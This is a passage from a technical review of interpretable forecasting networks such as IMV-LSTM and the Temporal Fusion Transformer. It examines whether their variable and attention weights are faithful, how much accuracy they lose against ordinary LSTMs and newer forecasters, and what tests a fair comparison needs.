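The dispute also applies to variable weights. If IMV-LSTM's rows for pollution, dew point and wind forecast 55, 57 and 56 µg/m³, any set of weights gives a forecast between 55 and 57. A weight of 0.9 for pollution explains almost nothing about this forecast, though it would matter a lot if the rows forecast 20, 80 and 50. One can check this by replacing each hour's weights with equal ones and recording how far the forecast moves. The similar test on the TFT, which replaced its changing selection weights with trained constants, slightly favoured the changing weights.

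New evidence from 2026 is mostly unfavourable. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, tested explanations of MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model that isn't recurrent. The explanations rank the last 128 time steps, so they concern lags and not variables. For each of 72 future steps, Li and colleagues replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset mean. A ranking passed if the forecast moved by a minimum amount and by clearly more than when they replaced random or bottom-ranked lags. These are the pass rates:

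| Ranking of the past time steps | ETTh1 | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| Attention weights | 21.8% | 13.3% | 15.6% | 54.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 48.5% |
| NVExplain | 99.1% | 88.9% | 67.1% | 96.3% |

Integrated gradients, an older post-hoc method, adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual values. Attention beat random ranking on only two of the four datasets. A second measure removed lags progressively. On every dataset except influenza, removing the lags with the least attention changed the forecast more than removing those with the most. On Weather, attention did well by the pass rate but slightly worse than a reversed ranking by the second measure (0.092 against about 0.097), so the choice of deletion measure alone can determine whether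 attention appears to match what drives the forecast.

NVExplain ranks lags by how much the model's internal state changes as the window moves forward, and on Weather the lags it ranks highest are mostly the most recent steps. Li and colleagues did not compare it with a ranking by recency alone, which might have passed their test nearly as often. Their doubts about attention do not depend on that comparison.

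The TFT's 0.42 on Weather and the 54.2% here count in favour of attention. Both come from the same weather station, whose measurements change slowly. Attention may be more reliable on smooth series, but two results on one dataset are not enough to show this.

### Three networks, three rankings

Guo and colleagues published the rankings of three networks for the NASDAQ 100 data. Each network puts a different company first. With 82 inputs, an equal share would be about 0.012:

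| Company | IMV-LSTM | DUAL | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetApp (NTAP) | **0.180** | 0.0036 | 0.0077 |
| Tractor Supply (TSCO) | 0.0003 | **0.123** | 0.0017 |
| Xilinx (XLNX) | 0.097 | 0.0036 | **0.032** |

The disagreement is more systematic than the table shows, because the eleven companies with the highest weights in DUAL are exactly the eleven with the lowest in RETAIN. This match is very unlikely to be chance. Those eleven price series probably share some feature, perhaps a trend or an unusual range of values, to which the two networks respond in opposite ways. If so, neither ranking seems to identify the companies that move the index.

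IMV-LSTM gives the index's own past an importance of 0.0005, about 380 times less than NetApp's. An index hardly moves in a minute, so its last value should be the best single predictor of the next one. An accurate network could do without that value, because the share prices together contain nearly the same information, but the 0.0005 would still mislead anyone who took it as a measure of how well the index's past predicts its next value.

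The networks also disagree on the smaller datasets. For room temperature, IMV-LSTM ranks the room's humidity first, with a weight of 0.34, while RETAIN ranks it second to last and DUAL ranks it last. But DUAL's 16 weights all lie between 0.059 and 0.066, so its order is practically meaningless. At the solar plant, IMV-LSTM ranks wind speed first, DUAL ranks humidity first and RETAIN ranks pressure first.

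The networks differ in accuracy and may use different inputs, so their different rankings do not prove that any ranking is unfaithful. The numbers also measure different things: an average posterior in IMV-LSTM, attention in DUAL and signed contributions in RETAIN. Finding out which explanations, if any, fit their own networks would require a deletion test on each. Guo and colleagues did not run these tests or report how much their rankings change between training runs.

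### Why correlated inputs make rankings unstable

Suppose two standardised variables, such as readings from two nearby pressure sensors, have a correlation of 0.99. One network forecasts $10x_1$ and another $5x_1 + 5x_2$, both in µg/m³ above a constant. The forecasts differ by $5(x_1 - x_2)$. Since $x_1 - x_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.99)} = 0.14$, the forecasts typically differ by 0.7 µg/m³. If the first network has an RMSE of 24, the second would have at most about 24.7, and only 24.01 if the difference is uncorrelated with the first network's errors. These accuracies are so close that the random starting weights can determine which network training produces. Yet the second sensor contributes nothing in the first network and half of the effect in the second.

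Both explanations would be faithful. The instability comes from the data, so a better attention mechanism would not remove it. A ranking from one trained network therefore can't show which of two correlated variables matters in the world.

Correlation also weakens the deletion tests. If a network uses whichever of two correlated sensors reads higher, deleting either one hardly changes the forecast, so deleting variables one at a time would make both look unimportant. Deleting both together reveals their joint effect. Like SHAP's usual shortcut, replacing only one variable can also create weather that never occurs. For example, shuffling only the dew-point record would pair frosty hours with dew points from humid summer days.

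Hertel and colleagues avoid this by hiding inputs during training. Their Transformer-based forecaster, SHAPformer, masks each group of inputs with 50% probability in every training example, so it learns to forecast from the rest. It can then forecast from any subset of its inputs without made-up replacement values, and SHAP contributions can be calculated directly from those forecasts. Correlated inputs share the contribution because the network has learned to use each without the others.

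Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with an ordinary Transformer on German electricity load. The two had almost the same forecast error, but SHAPformer relied mainly on last week's load, while the ordinary Transformer relied more on the hour and the weekday, according to the sampling-based explanations. Hertel and colleagues consider both approaches reasonable. Here again, the explanations differ because several models fit the same data about equally well. They also suggest training other kinds of model the same way, by randomly dropping inputs, which would work for a recurrent network too.

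### A checklist before publishing the weights

None of these tests is sufficient alone, but together they catch most of the failures above. They cost computing time and little else.

1. Group near-duplicate inputs before training, or at least report their weights as a sum.
2. Add one series of random noise to the inputs. A variable whose weight isn't clearly above the noise should not appear in the published ranking.
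3. Train at least ten networks that differ only in their random seed, and report the range of each variable's weight as well as the average.
4. Replace the weights with equal ones, and then with their averages over the dataset. If the forecasts barely move, the weights cannot explain individual forecasts.
5. Delete variables from the trained network, singly and in correlated groups, and compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for several values of $k$. Take replacement values from similar hours, or train the network with randomly hidden inputs so that missing ones are familiar to it.
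6. Run the same deletions with random rankings on the same network. A score has no meaning without this baseline, since it depends on how widely the network spreads its influence.
7. If the purpose is to drop instruments, retrain on the top half and on many random halves of the same size. State whether the target's own history was always among the inputs.
8. Generate artificial data with the same number of variables and similar correlations, choose which inputs matter, and repeat the whole procedure. If the network's weights miss the answer there, they deserve no more trust on the real data.

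## Measuring the accuracy cost against an ordinary recurrent network

The accuracy cost of an interpretable recurrent network is how much more error it makes than an ordinary one trained for the same task. If an LSTM forecasts Beijing's air pollution with an RMSE of 25 µg/m³, and a network with a separate memory for each input variable has an RMSE of 26, its error is 4% higher. Few published comparisons measure this cleanly, because in most of them the ordinary network is missing, badly trained, or different from the interpretable one in several ways.

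### What a fair test needs

The ordinary LSTM should differ from the interpretable network only in the interpretable part. Both should read the same look-back window and train on the same hours. The data has to be split in date order, with the earliest years for training, a later period for choosing the settings and the last period for testing. A random split would put neighbouring hours, such as three and four o'clock on the same day, in the training and test data, and a network could do well by memorising the training value and repeating it for the test hour.

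Researchers tend to spend more effort on their own network than on its rivals, so a fair test tries the same number of settings for each. The inputs also have to suit the network. *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Xing and Kaheh, 2026) first compared several models, including an LSTM, on the same table of weather, calendar and past-demand features. The LSTM did much worse than the decision-tree models. When the researchers trained the same LSTM on windows of consecutive hours instead, its RMSE fell about tenfold. Lengthening the window from 24 to 168 hours cut the RMSE by another 18%. Comparing a network with an LSTM trained on unsuitable inputs can therefore make the network look more accurate than it would in a fair test.

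Each network also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the RMSE of both networks varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 µg/m³, which is typical for Beijing, then with five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.16 µg/m³. A 1% increase in RMSE, or about 0.27 µg/m³, could then be due to chance. With twenty runs each, the standard error is 0.08 µg/m³.

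The comparison should also include a naive forecast, such as repeating the last value. *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (2026) tested an LSTM and several newer networks on forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. The LSTM had a normalised RMSE of 0.72, and no model beat the naive forecast's 0.52. When the interpretable and ordinary networks are both less accurate than the naive forecast, the gap between them is weak evidence of how much accuracy a network loses by being interpretable.

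### IMV-LSTM in 2019: no ordinary LSTM

Guo and colleagues met several of these conditions. They searched the same learning rates, dropout rates and weight penalties for all neural networks, tried six layer sizes for the baselines and four for IMV-LSTM, and averaged five runs. But they did not report results for an ordinary LSTM. The cells give RMSE and MAE:

| Model | Beijing PM2.5 | Solar plant | Room temperature | NASDAQ 100 |
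|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural time series model | 52.51 / 47.35 | 231.43 / 193.23 | 0.039 / 0.033 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| ARIMAX | 42.51 / 40.23 | 225.54 / 193.42 | 0.060 / 0.053 | 0.34 / 0.23 |
| Random forest | 38.84 / 22.27 | 164.23 / 130.90 | 0.045 / 0.032 | 0.31 / 0.27 |
| Boosted trees | 25.28 / 15.93 | 164.10 / 131.47 | 0.017 / 0.013 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Regularised linear regression | 26.31 / 15.91 | 168.22 / 137.04 | 0.018 / 0.015 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
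| DUAL | 25.31 / 16.21 | 163.29 / 130.87 | 0.019 / 0.015 | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| RETAIN | 31.12 / 20.11 | 250.69 / 190.11 | 0.048 / 0.037 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 / 15.23 | 157.32 / 128.42 | 0.015 / 0.012 | 0.27 / 0.23 |
| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 / 14.87 | 156.32 / 127.42 | 0.009 / 0.006 | 0.09 / 0.07 |

IMV-Tensor has the lowest error on all four datasets, but on the Beijing data its RMSE is only 1.0 µg/m³ lower than that of boosted trees. The standard errors are 0.45 for IMV-Tensor and 1.01 for the trees, so this lead is about as large as its uncertainty. On the solar plant and room temperature data, the leads are many times larger than the standard errors. On the NASDAQ data, RETAIN's RMSE of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.07, so RETAIN may not be less accurate than IMV-Tensor, which has an RMSE of 0.09.

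Some of the baselines look weak. ARIMAX and the regularised regression both forecast with a linear function of past values, yet their RMSEs for Beijing are 42.5 and 26.3. The gap probably comes from how Guo and colleagues set up ARIMAX, fixing its orders at the length of the window, rather than from any limit of linear models.

Guo and colleagues conclude that hidden states that mix all variables hurt prediction as well as interpretation, because IMV-LSTM forecast more accurately than DUAL and RETAIN. But those two networks also weight their inputs with attention, and RETAIN has no recurrent layer between its weighted inputs and the forecast. Either feature could explain their higher errors. Only a comparison with an ordinary LSTM would show whether mixing the variables makes forecasts less accurate.

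### The same city in 2023

Wang and colleagues did include an ordinary LSTM when they tested DeLELSTM, and they used the same five years of Beijing data. These are the averages of five runs, with standard deviations where they matter:

| Network | Beijing RMSE | Beijing MAE | Electricity RMSE | Exchange rate RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 26.57 ± 0.15 | 13.47 | 5.10 ± 6.37 | 0.0026 |
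| RETAIN | 24.91 ± 0.18 | 13.40 | 2.67 ± 0.26 | 0.0025 |
| IMV-Full | 28.47 ± 0.26 | 14.09 | 2.03 ± 0.10 | 0.0026 |
| IMV-Tensor | 28.87 ± 0.28 | 14.48 | 2.61 ± 0.95 | 0.0026 |
| DeLELSTM | 26.61 ± 0.47 | 13.55 | 1.72 ± 0.04 | 0.0023 |

On the Beijing data, RETAIN's RMSE was 28% higher than IMV-Tensor's in the 2019 paper but is 14% lower in the second paper. There, IMV-Tensor's RMSE is 8.7% higher than the ordinary LSTM's, IMV-Full's is 7.1% higher, and RETAIN's is 6.2% lower. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, so random seeds cannot explain the reversed ranking.

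Part of the explanation is that the two papers set different tasks. In the 2019 paper, every forecast used the previous ten hours. Wang and colleagues started each day's sequence at midnight and forecast each hour from the earlier hours of that day, so their 2 a.m. forecast used two readings per variable and their 11 p.m. forecast used 23. The test periods probably differ as well. IMV-Tensor's MAE is slightly lower in 2023 than in 2019 (14.5 against 14.9), while its RMSE is much higher (28.9 against 24.3). A test period with a few sudden jumps in pollution would have this effect, because RMSE gives more weight to large errors. The figures are therefore not comparable between the papers, and only the order within each paper is meaningful.

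The tuning differed too, and in a way that probably hurt IMV-LSTM in 2023. Wang and colleagues tried hidden sizes of 32, 64 and 128 for every network. If that number counts the units per variable, as it does in DeLELSTM's equations, equal sizes produce very unequal networks:

| Network, eight variables | Smallest tried in 2023 | Largest tried in 2023 | Range in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 5,248 | 70,144 | not tested |
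| IMV-Tensor | 34,816 | 532,480 | 3,840 to 21,600 |
| IMV-Full | 212,224 | 3,306,496 | 22,320 to 130,800 |

These are the parameters of the recurrent layer alone. The smallest IMV-Tensor of 2023 would be larger than the largest of 2019. Wang and colleagues don't list dropout or a weight penalty among the settings they searched, and both would help an oversized network. The 7% to 9% loss in accuracy may therefore be partly due to overfitting.

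RETAIN seems to have been poorly trained in the 2019 comparison. Its forecast is a sum of readings multiplied by coefficients that recurrent networks produce. If those coefficients depend only on the hour's position in the window, RETAIN becomes an ordinary linear regression, so a well-trained RETAIN should not do much worse than one. In 2019, however, its RMSE was 18% higher than the regularised regression's for Beijing and 49% higher for the solar plant. The 2023 result is more believable, and it means that a network with signed contributions can match or beat an ordinary LSTM at forecasting the next hour's pollution. The advantage is mostly in reducing large errors, since the two networks' MAEs differ by only 0.5%.

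DeLELSTM and the ordinary LSTM are almost equally accurate for Beijing. The difference of 0.05 µg/m³ has a standard error of about 0.22, so the data are consistent with anything from a 1.5% gain in accuracy to a 1.8% loss. Similar accuracy is unsurprising, because DeLELSTM contains an ordinary LSTM and forecasts from an approximation of its hidden state.

### One failed run

In the electricity column, all four interpretable networks have about half the ordinary LSTM's error or less, but this gap may come from a single bad LSTM run. The LSTM's standard deviation is larger than its mean, and one run with an RMSE of about 16.5 and four with about 2.3 would produce both figures. Two equally bad runs would not, because the other three would then need an RMSE below 0.5, far better than any network in the table achieved.

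If this reconstruction is right, a typical run of the ordinary LSTM does about as well as the two versions of IMV-LSTM, and DeLELSTM's advantage shrinks from 66% to about a quarter or less. That advantage may disappear with better inputs. In the retraining test by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary LSTM had an RMSE of about 1.69 with three of the four selections of variables, slightly lower than DeLELSTM's 1.72 with all the variables.

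A run with seven times the usual error would stand out in the validation data, and anyone building a forecasting service would discard it and train again. Including such runs in a network's reported error would be fair only if nobody could spot them in advance. Unstable training is still a drawback, so it is better to report the median error and the number of failed runs separately, and to apply the same rule for discarding runs to all networks.

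The exchange-rate data provide little evidence about the accuracy cost. DeLELSTM's RMSE is about 10% lower than the ordinary LSTM's, but all five networks have the same MAE to four decimal places.

### FocusLearn

Su and colleagues compared FocusLearn with an LSTM, with XGBoost (a program for boosted trees) and with two additive models. The neural additive model, NAM, gives every input feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. SPAM also allows products of features. The first two columns of the table give the total absolute error as a share of the total of the true values, so lower is better. The last two give the share of correct answers:

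| Model | Beijing PM2.5, error | Hearing-aid use, error | Eyes open or closed, accuracy | Rain tomorrow, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocusLearn | 16.4% | 8.1% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| LSTM | 17.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| XGBoost | 17.1% | 68.5% | 69.6% | 84.7% |
| NAM | 42.1% | 66.6% | 54.3% | 81.7% |
| SPAM | 27.8% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 83.7% |

FocusLearn's error is 8% lower than the LSTM's for pollution and 21% higher for hearing-aid use. Its rain forecasts are one percentage point more accurate, on data where always forecasting a dry day would be correct about 79% of the time.

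FocusLearn's largest lead over the LSTM is on the eye data, where the LSTM failed to train. The LSTM's accuracy there is exactly 50%, its AUC is 0.5 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averages 0.267. A network that answered "1" for every example in two runs and "0" for every example in the other three would get these figures on a test set with equal numbers of both. The tuning procedure had set the LSTM's learning rate to 0.733, 20 to 90 times higher than on the other three datasets.

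Besides the relative error in the table, Su and colleagues report the MASE, which divides a model's average miss by that of a simple benchmark forecast. By the usual formulas, dividing the MASE by the relative error cancels the model's misses and leaves a number that depends only on the test data, so it should be the same for every model. For hearing-aid use, it is 18 to 19 for four of the models and 1.6 for XGBoost. They must have scored XGBoost on different values, and they mention preparing its data differently, so its 68.5% error is not evidence of how accurate boosted trees are.

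For the pollution data, the same number is about 1, so the benchmark's average error was about as large as the average pollution level. Repeating the previous hour's reading would be far more accurate. FocusLearn's low MASE of 0.165 therefore doesn't show that it beats the simplest hourly forecast.

A trained FocusLearn is an additive model like NAM, but it uses ten features instead of 16. A large enough NAM could imitate it by setting the functions of the other six features to zero. Additive models can therefore reach an error of 16.4%, so NAM's error of 42.1% must come mostly from the way it was trained rather than from its additive form.

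FocusLearn has no recurrent memory once its training ends, so these results do not isolate the cost of interpretability in a recurrent network. The comparison does show that a sum of ten simple curves can come close to an LSTM on such data, provided that the LSTM made good use of past data.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer against the LSTM

The TFT adds variable selection, an attention layer and separate channels for static and future inputs to an LSTM encoder and decoder. A comparison with an ordinary LSTM therefore combines the accuracy lost to the interpretable parts with the accuracy gained from the others.

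The most careful comparison is in the river-flow study by Rasiya Koya and Roy. They trained ten networks of each kind and averaged the simulations for each kind. They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observed flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The median over the 531 US catchments was 0.821 for the TFT and 0.820 for the LSTM. In an earlier benchmark by other researchers on these catchments, an LSTM scored 0.821 and a conventional hydrological model scored 0.705.

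The TFT had a small advantage in tuning. Rasiya Koya and Roy searched a grid of up to 162 combinations of settings for the TFT, but took the LSTM's settings from earlier work that had tuned them for this kind of data. Each network kept its settings for a second collection of data from five countries. The TFT's efficiency on this collection was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the LSTM's in the United States, Brazil and Great Britain, 0.01 lower in Australia and equal in Chile. On the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation with errors in the average and the spread, the LSTM was better in four countries and equal in Chile.

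Averaging ten networks affected the score far more than the choice of network did. The best single LSTM, chosen on validation data, scored 0.792, and the average of ten scored 0.820. However, averaging makes some models harder to interpret. In an additive model, the average of a variable's ten contributions is exactly its contribution to the averaged forecast. But each TFT network multiplies its selection weights by different vectors, so an average of ten sets of weights does not describe the combined forecast.

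Results on electricity data are more mixed. In *Deep Learning for Time-Series Forecasting With Exogenous Variables in Energy Consumption*, Mohammadi, Napoles and Salgueiro (2025) used 1.6 million smart meter readings from London. The TFT performed best on a subset with little variability, with an RMSE of 2.90. On the larger and noisier dataset, the best model was DeepAR, with an RMSE of 3.31. DeepAR is a recurrent network that outputs a probability distribution and does not show each variable's contribution. The ordinary LSTM had higher errors, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to difficulty using the exogenous variables.

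A larger gap appears in the work of Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, who forecast the next 24 hours of electricity use in a building of the University of Palermo. The TFT had a MAPE of 7.40% and the LSTM 9.87%. This is a comparison of two whole set-ups, and the TFT's was better in almost every respect:

- The TFT had 313,007 parameters and the LSTM 38,680.
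- The TFT's training windows started at every hour and the LSTM's only once a day. With three years of data, of which 80% served for training, that makes about 20,900 windows against 870.
- The TFT knew the month and the day of the week for the hours it had to forecast. The LSTM did not get them as future inputs.
- The TFT trained on a loss whose median forecast minimises absolute errors, and the LSTM trained on squared errors. The LSTM's disadvantage is accordingly 27% in MAE but only 14% in RMSE.

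Nicola and colleagues' significance tests strongly favoured the TFT. Such tests can show that one set of forecasts is better than another, but not which of these differences is responsible. The TFT took 11 times as long to train per pass through the data and 21 times as long to make a forecast.

The TFT was about as accurate as the ordinary recurrent network when both had suitable settings and the same inputs. Where the TFT was much more accurate, it had other advantages.

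### When separate memories should help or hurt

Partitioning the memory removes most of the weights that let variables interact. This can raise or lower the error, depending on how much the interactions matter and how much data there is to learn them from.

Linear regression roughly illustrates the trade-off between leaving out interactions and having more weights to estimate. Estimating $p$ weights from $n$ examples adds about $\sigma^2 p/n$ to the mean squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Eight variables over ten hours need 80 weights, and the products of all pairs of variables within each hour add 28 × 10 = 280 more. Suppose that these products, if their weights were known exactly, would lower the mean squared error by 5% of $\sigma^2$. With 3,200 examples, estimating their weights adds about 9% of $\sigma^2$, so the model without interactions is more accurate.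 With 40,000 examples, it adds only 0.7%, so leaving the products out raises the error by more than 4% of $\sigma^2$. The two models are equally accurate at 5,600 examples. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, particularly with dropout and early stopping, but more examples should favor including interactions there too.

The 2019 results of Guo and colleagues fit this pattern. IMV-Full has shared gates and IMV-Tensor doesn't, so the comparison between them shows the effect of removing weights. The table assumes ten units per variable:

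| Dataset | Variables | Training sequences | IMV-Full parameters per sequence | IMV-Tensor's RMSE compared with IMV-Full's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing PM2.5 | 8 | under 41,700 | at least 0.5 | 0.7% lower |
| Solar plant | 10 | about 14,600 | 2.4 | 0.6% lower |
| Room temperature | 17 | 3,200 | 31 | 40% lower |
| NASDAQ 100 | 82 | 35,100 | 64 | 67% lower |

The separate gates helped most where IMV-Full had far more parameters than examples. There are only four datasets, and those with the most parameters per example also have the most variables, so it's impossible to tell which of the two matters. Also, a stock index is a weighted sum of share prices, so a network gains little from letting the prices interact.

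The opposite case is a dataset with few variables, plenty of data and strong interactions, such as smog that builds up only when the air is both damp and still. Shared gates had their largest advantage, only 2.3%, on Guo and Lin's artificial data, in which two inputs jointly drive the target.

Preventing variables from interacting in the memory may not be the main cause of the lost accuracy, however. In the Beijing results of Wang and colleagues, the RMSE rises by 1.90 µg/m³ from the ordinary LSTM to IMV-Full, and by another 0.40 from IMV-Full to IMV-Tensor. IMV-Full still lets variables interact through its gates, so most of the loss comes from something the two versions share. They share their size, the row-by-row candidate and the mixture attention, which cannot learn to add up the effects of two variables.

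### An experiment that would isolate the cost

To find out which part is responsible, a builder can go from the ordinary LSTM to IMV-Tensor one change at a time:

| Network | Memory | Output | Compare with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary LSTM | small feedforward network | | |
| B | one LSTM per variable | the same feedforward network, reading all rows | A | the cost of separate memories |
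| C | one LSTM per variable | weighted sum of all rows | B | the cost of an additive forecast |
| D | one LSTM per variable | mixture attention, trained on squared error | B | the cost of averaging separate forecasts |
| E | one LSTM per variable | mixture attention, trained on the mixture likelihood | D | the cost of the 2019 loss |

Network B has no interpretable output because its feedforward network mixes the rows again. It is included to separate the effect of the memory from that of the output. C gives signed contributions, and E gives the weights and importances of IMV-LSTM. A version of B with shared gates would show how much IMV-Full gains by letting variables interact in the gates.

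Each comparison between A and the others should be run twice, once with equal numbers of units and once with about equal numbers of parameters. For Beijing, this means comparing an ordinary LSTM with 80 units first to rows of ten units, and then to rows of 29. Every network should be tried with the same number of random settings, say 50, drawn from the same ranges of learning rate, dropout and weight penalty. The setting that does best on the validation data is then run twenty more times, and those runs give the final figures.

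Training with several seeds only measures the variation caused by randomness in training. Results also depend on the test period, so the builder can repeat the whole procedure for several years, for example by training on 2010 to 2012 and testing on 2013, then training on data through 2013 and testing on 2014. The last part of each training period is used for validation. The same table should include two baselines, a forecast that repeats the last observed value and a regularised linear regression, and should cover forecasts 24 hours ahead as well as one hour ahead.

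Artificial data can then show how the accuracy cost grows with the strength of the interactions. For two independent standard normal inputs and the target $y = x_1 + x_2 + \gamma x_1 x_2$, no additive network can fit the last term, which makes up a share $\gamma^2/(2+\gamma^2)$ of the variance. That share is 11% for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 33% for $\gamma = 1$. Any error of network C above that share comes from training. Running the same test with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples would show how many examples the ordinary LSTM needs to become more accurate than the network with separate memories.

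If most of the accuracy loss on real data is between B and D or E, a builder can keep the separate memories and replace only the output. If it is between A and B, the builder can let selected variables share a row, but they then share a single weight.

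## Comparing with the most accurate forecasters of 2025 and 2026

A pollution service choosing a model needs to know how much more accurate its forecasts would be with the best model of any kind. That difference includes the accuracy lost by showing each variable's contribution, as well as the effects of newer designs, better tuning and any extra information the other model receives.

### A benchmark from July 2026

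Zheng and colleagues also compared forecast errors on five standard datasets. They used three of these, ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather, in the deletion test as well. The other two, ETTh2 and ETTm2, hold the same measurements as ETTh1 and ETTm1 for a second electrical transformer. Each model reads the past 96 steps and forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. The 96 steps cover four days of ETTh1, one day of ETTm1 and 16 hours of Weather, which has a reading every ten minutes. The longest forecast on hourly data therefore covers 30 days, using four days of input.

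The errors have no unit, because each series is first rescaled by its mean and standard deviation in the training period. An MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical miss of half a standard deviation. Every series in a dataset is a target, and the figures below average the MSE over all series and all four horizons:

| Model | What a user can see | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Weather | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
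| TFT | selection and attention weights | 0.581 | 0.448 | 0.487 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.420 |
| DLinear | all weights of a linear model | 0.456 | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| PatchDecomp | contribution of each stretch of the past | 0.456 | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| IB-Forecast | which stretches it used | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| iTransformer | nothing | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.407 | 0.288 | 0.258 | 0.358 |
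| PatchTST | nothing | 0.469 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.356 |
| TQNet | nothing | 0.441 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.343 |

The black-box TQNet and the interpretable IB-Forecast are tied, because the 0.001 difference between them is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. The TFT, the only recurrent network in the table, has an MSE 22% higher than TQNet's, which is about 11% higher in RMSE. These figures are averages across datasets, and the gaps between models vary widely from one dataset to another. DLinear is 3% behind TQNet on ETTh1 but 48% behind on ETTh2.

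The TFT's 22% deficit probably overstates the accuracy it gives up. As in the deletion test, the TFT ran without its inputs for information known in advance, so it had no information about the time of day. TQNet and IB-Forecast did, because both learn a daily cycle and look up the current position in it. Removing the learned cycle from IB-Forecast raised its MSE on ETTh1 by 10% at the shortest horizon, so the missing time of day could explain part of the TFT's 32% deficit on that dataset. On the other hand, the TFT received as much tuning as IB-Forecast, while the figures for DLinear and the black-box models come from the TQNet paper.

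None of the five datasets has exogenous variables, such as wind or holidays, that help to forecast something else. This matters for ProtoTS, which compares each input window with a set of learned typical curves and forecasts a weighted mix of them. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025, *ProtoTS*) designed it for tasks with many exogenous variables whose future values are known, and reported an MSE 48% below the best competitor's on one such dataset of electricity load. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, where ProtoTS had to forecast each series from its own past, its MSE was 37% to 48% higher than IB-Forecast's on three of the four transformer datasets. These benchmarks alone therefore don't establish how the models would rank at a task such as forecasting pollution from the weather.

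### Reading less of the past

IB-Forecast has a setting for the share of the past it may use, which makes it possible to measure directly how restricting the input affects accuracy. Zheng and colleagues retrained it with targets from 5% to 50% and compared each version with one that reads the whole input. When the network read 13% to 20% of the input, its MSE was at most 3.4% higher on ETTh1, 3.5% on ETTm1 and 2% on Weather, and its MAE was up to about 6% higher.

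On ETTm1, the loss in accuracy shrank steadily, from about 6% when the network read 3% of the input to almost nothing when it read half. Results differed on the other two datasets because an unrestricted network already used only part of the input, about 20% on ETTh1 and 40% to 50% on Weather. A limit of 20% therefore had little effect.

The benchmark errors and the sparse masks may not come from the same trained networks. On ETTh1 at the shortest horizon, the benchmark MSE is 0.382, while the version that used 14% of the input had an MSE of 0.388 and a version that used all of it had 0.380. The differences are small, but a user who wants the short explanation that a sparse mask gives should expect an MSE of 0.388.

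IB-Forecast was less accurate by a larger margin in two other tests. On artificial data in which a few short pulses determine the future, its MSE was 0.30, compared with about 0.16 for PatchDecomp, which can read the whole window. Zheng and colleagues call this a worst case, because missing a single pulse loses most of the signal. On road traffic, with 862 series, IB-Forecast's MSE was 9% higher than TQNet's. Doubling the width or depth of the network that chooses the patches made almost no difference. The gap is more likely to arise because IB-Forecast forecasts each road from its own past, while TQNet can also use the other 861, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

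IB-Forecast loses this accuracy because it uses less of each series' past. It does not show what wind contributed to pollution, so the loss can't be attributed to that.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer on German electricity load

Hertel and colleagues gave the TFT the inputs that the July benchmark left out. Their models read one week of hourly electricity load from the German grid operator TransnetBW and forecast the next week. The inputs included the hour, weekday, month, holidays, temperature and rain, for the future week as well as the past one. The artificial load data described earlier served as a second test. The cells give the error on each:

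| Model | Artificial data, RMSE | TransnetBW, RMSE in MW | TransnetBW, MAE in MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | 0.152 | 652.3 | 395.5 |
| Linear regression | 0.149 | 553.7 | 395.0 |
| XGBoost | 0.119 | 387.0 | 274.2 |
| TFT | 0.059 | 390.8 ± 49.9 | 251.9 ± 24.3 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.059 | 263.1 ± 9.1 | 197.3 ± 8.3 |
| SHAPformer | 0.060 | 265.9 ± 9.6 | 203.3 ± 8.9 |

On real load, the TFT's RMSE is 49% higher than the plain Transformer's. Hertel and colleagues give two reasons. The TFT's results varied much more between its five training runs, although even its best run was worse than every run of the Transformer. It also made large errors in the days before Christmas. The TFT uses causal attention, so its forecast for a given hour cannot use inputs for later hours. When it forecast 22 December, it could not use the fact that the 25th was a holiday, even though that was in its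 input data, whereas the Transformer could. The TFT's MAE is only 28% higher, as one would expect if a few very large errors caused much of the gap in RMSE.

Neither reason concerns variable selection, the part that makes the TFT interpretable. Causal attention is a separate design choice, and a builder could let the attention layer look ahead among the known future inputs without changing how the selection weights are computed. Training several networks and keeping the one with the lowest validation error partly remedies unstable training. The two models also differ in architecture, since the TFT contains LSTMs and a single attention layer, while the Transformer stacks several attention layers.

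The 49% is therefore a real loss for someone who installs the standard TFT, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by showing each variable's contribution. Measuring that would require replacing the selection network with an ordinary layer that mixes all variables and leaving the rest unchanged. The closest experiment is by Lim and colleagues, who replaced the changing weights with constants and got slightly worse forecasts.

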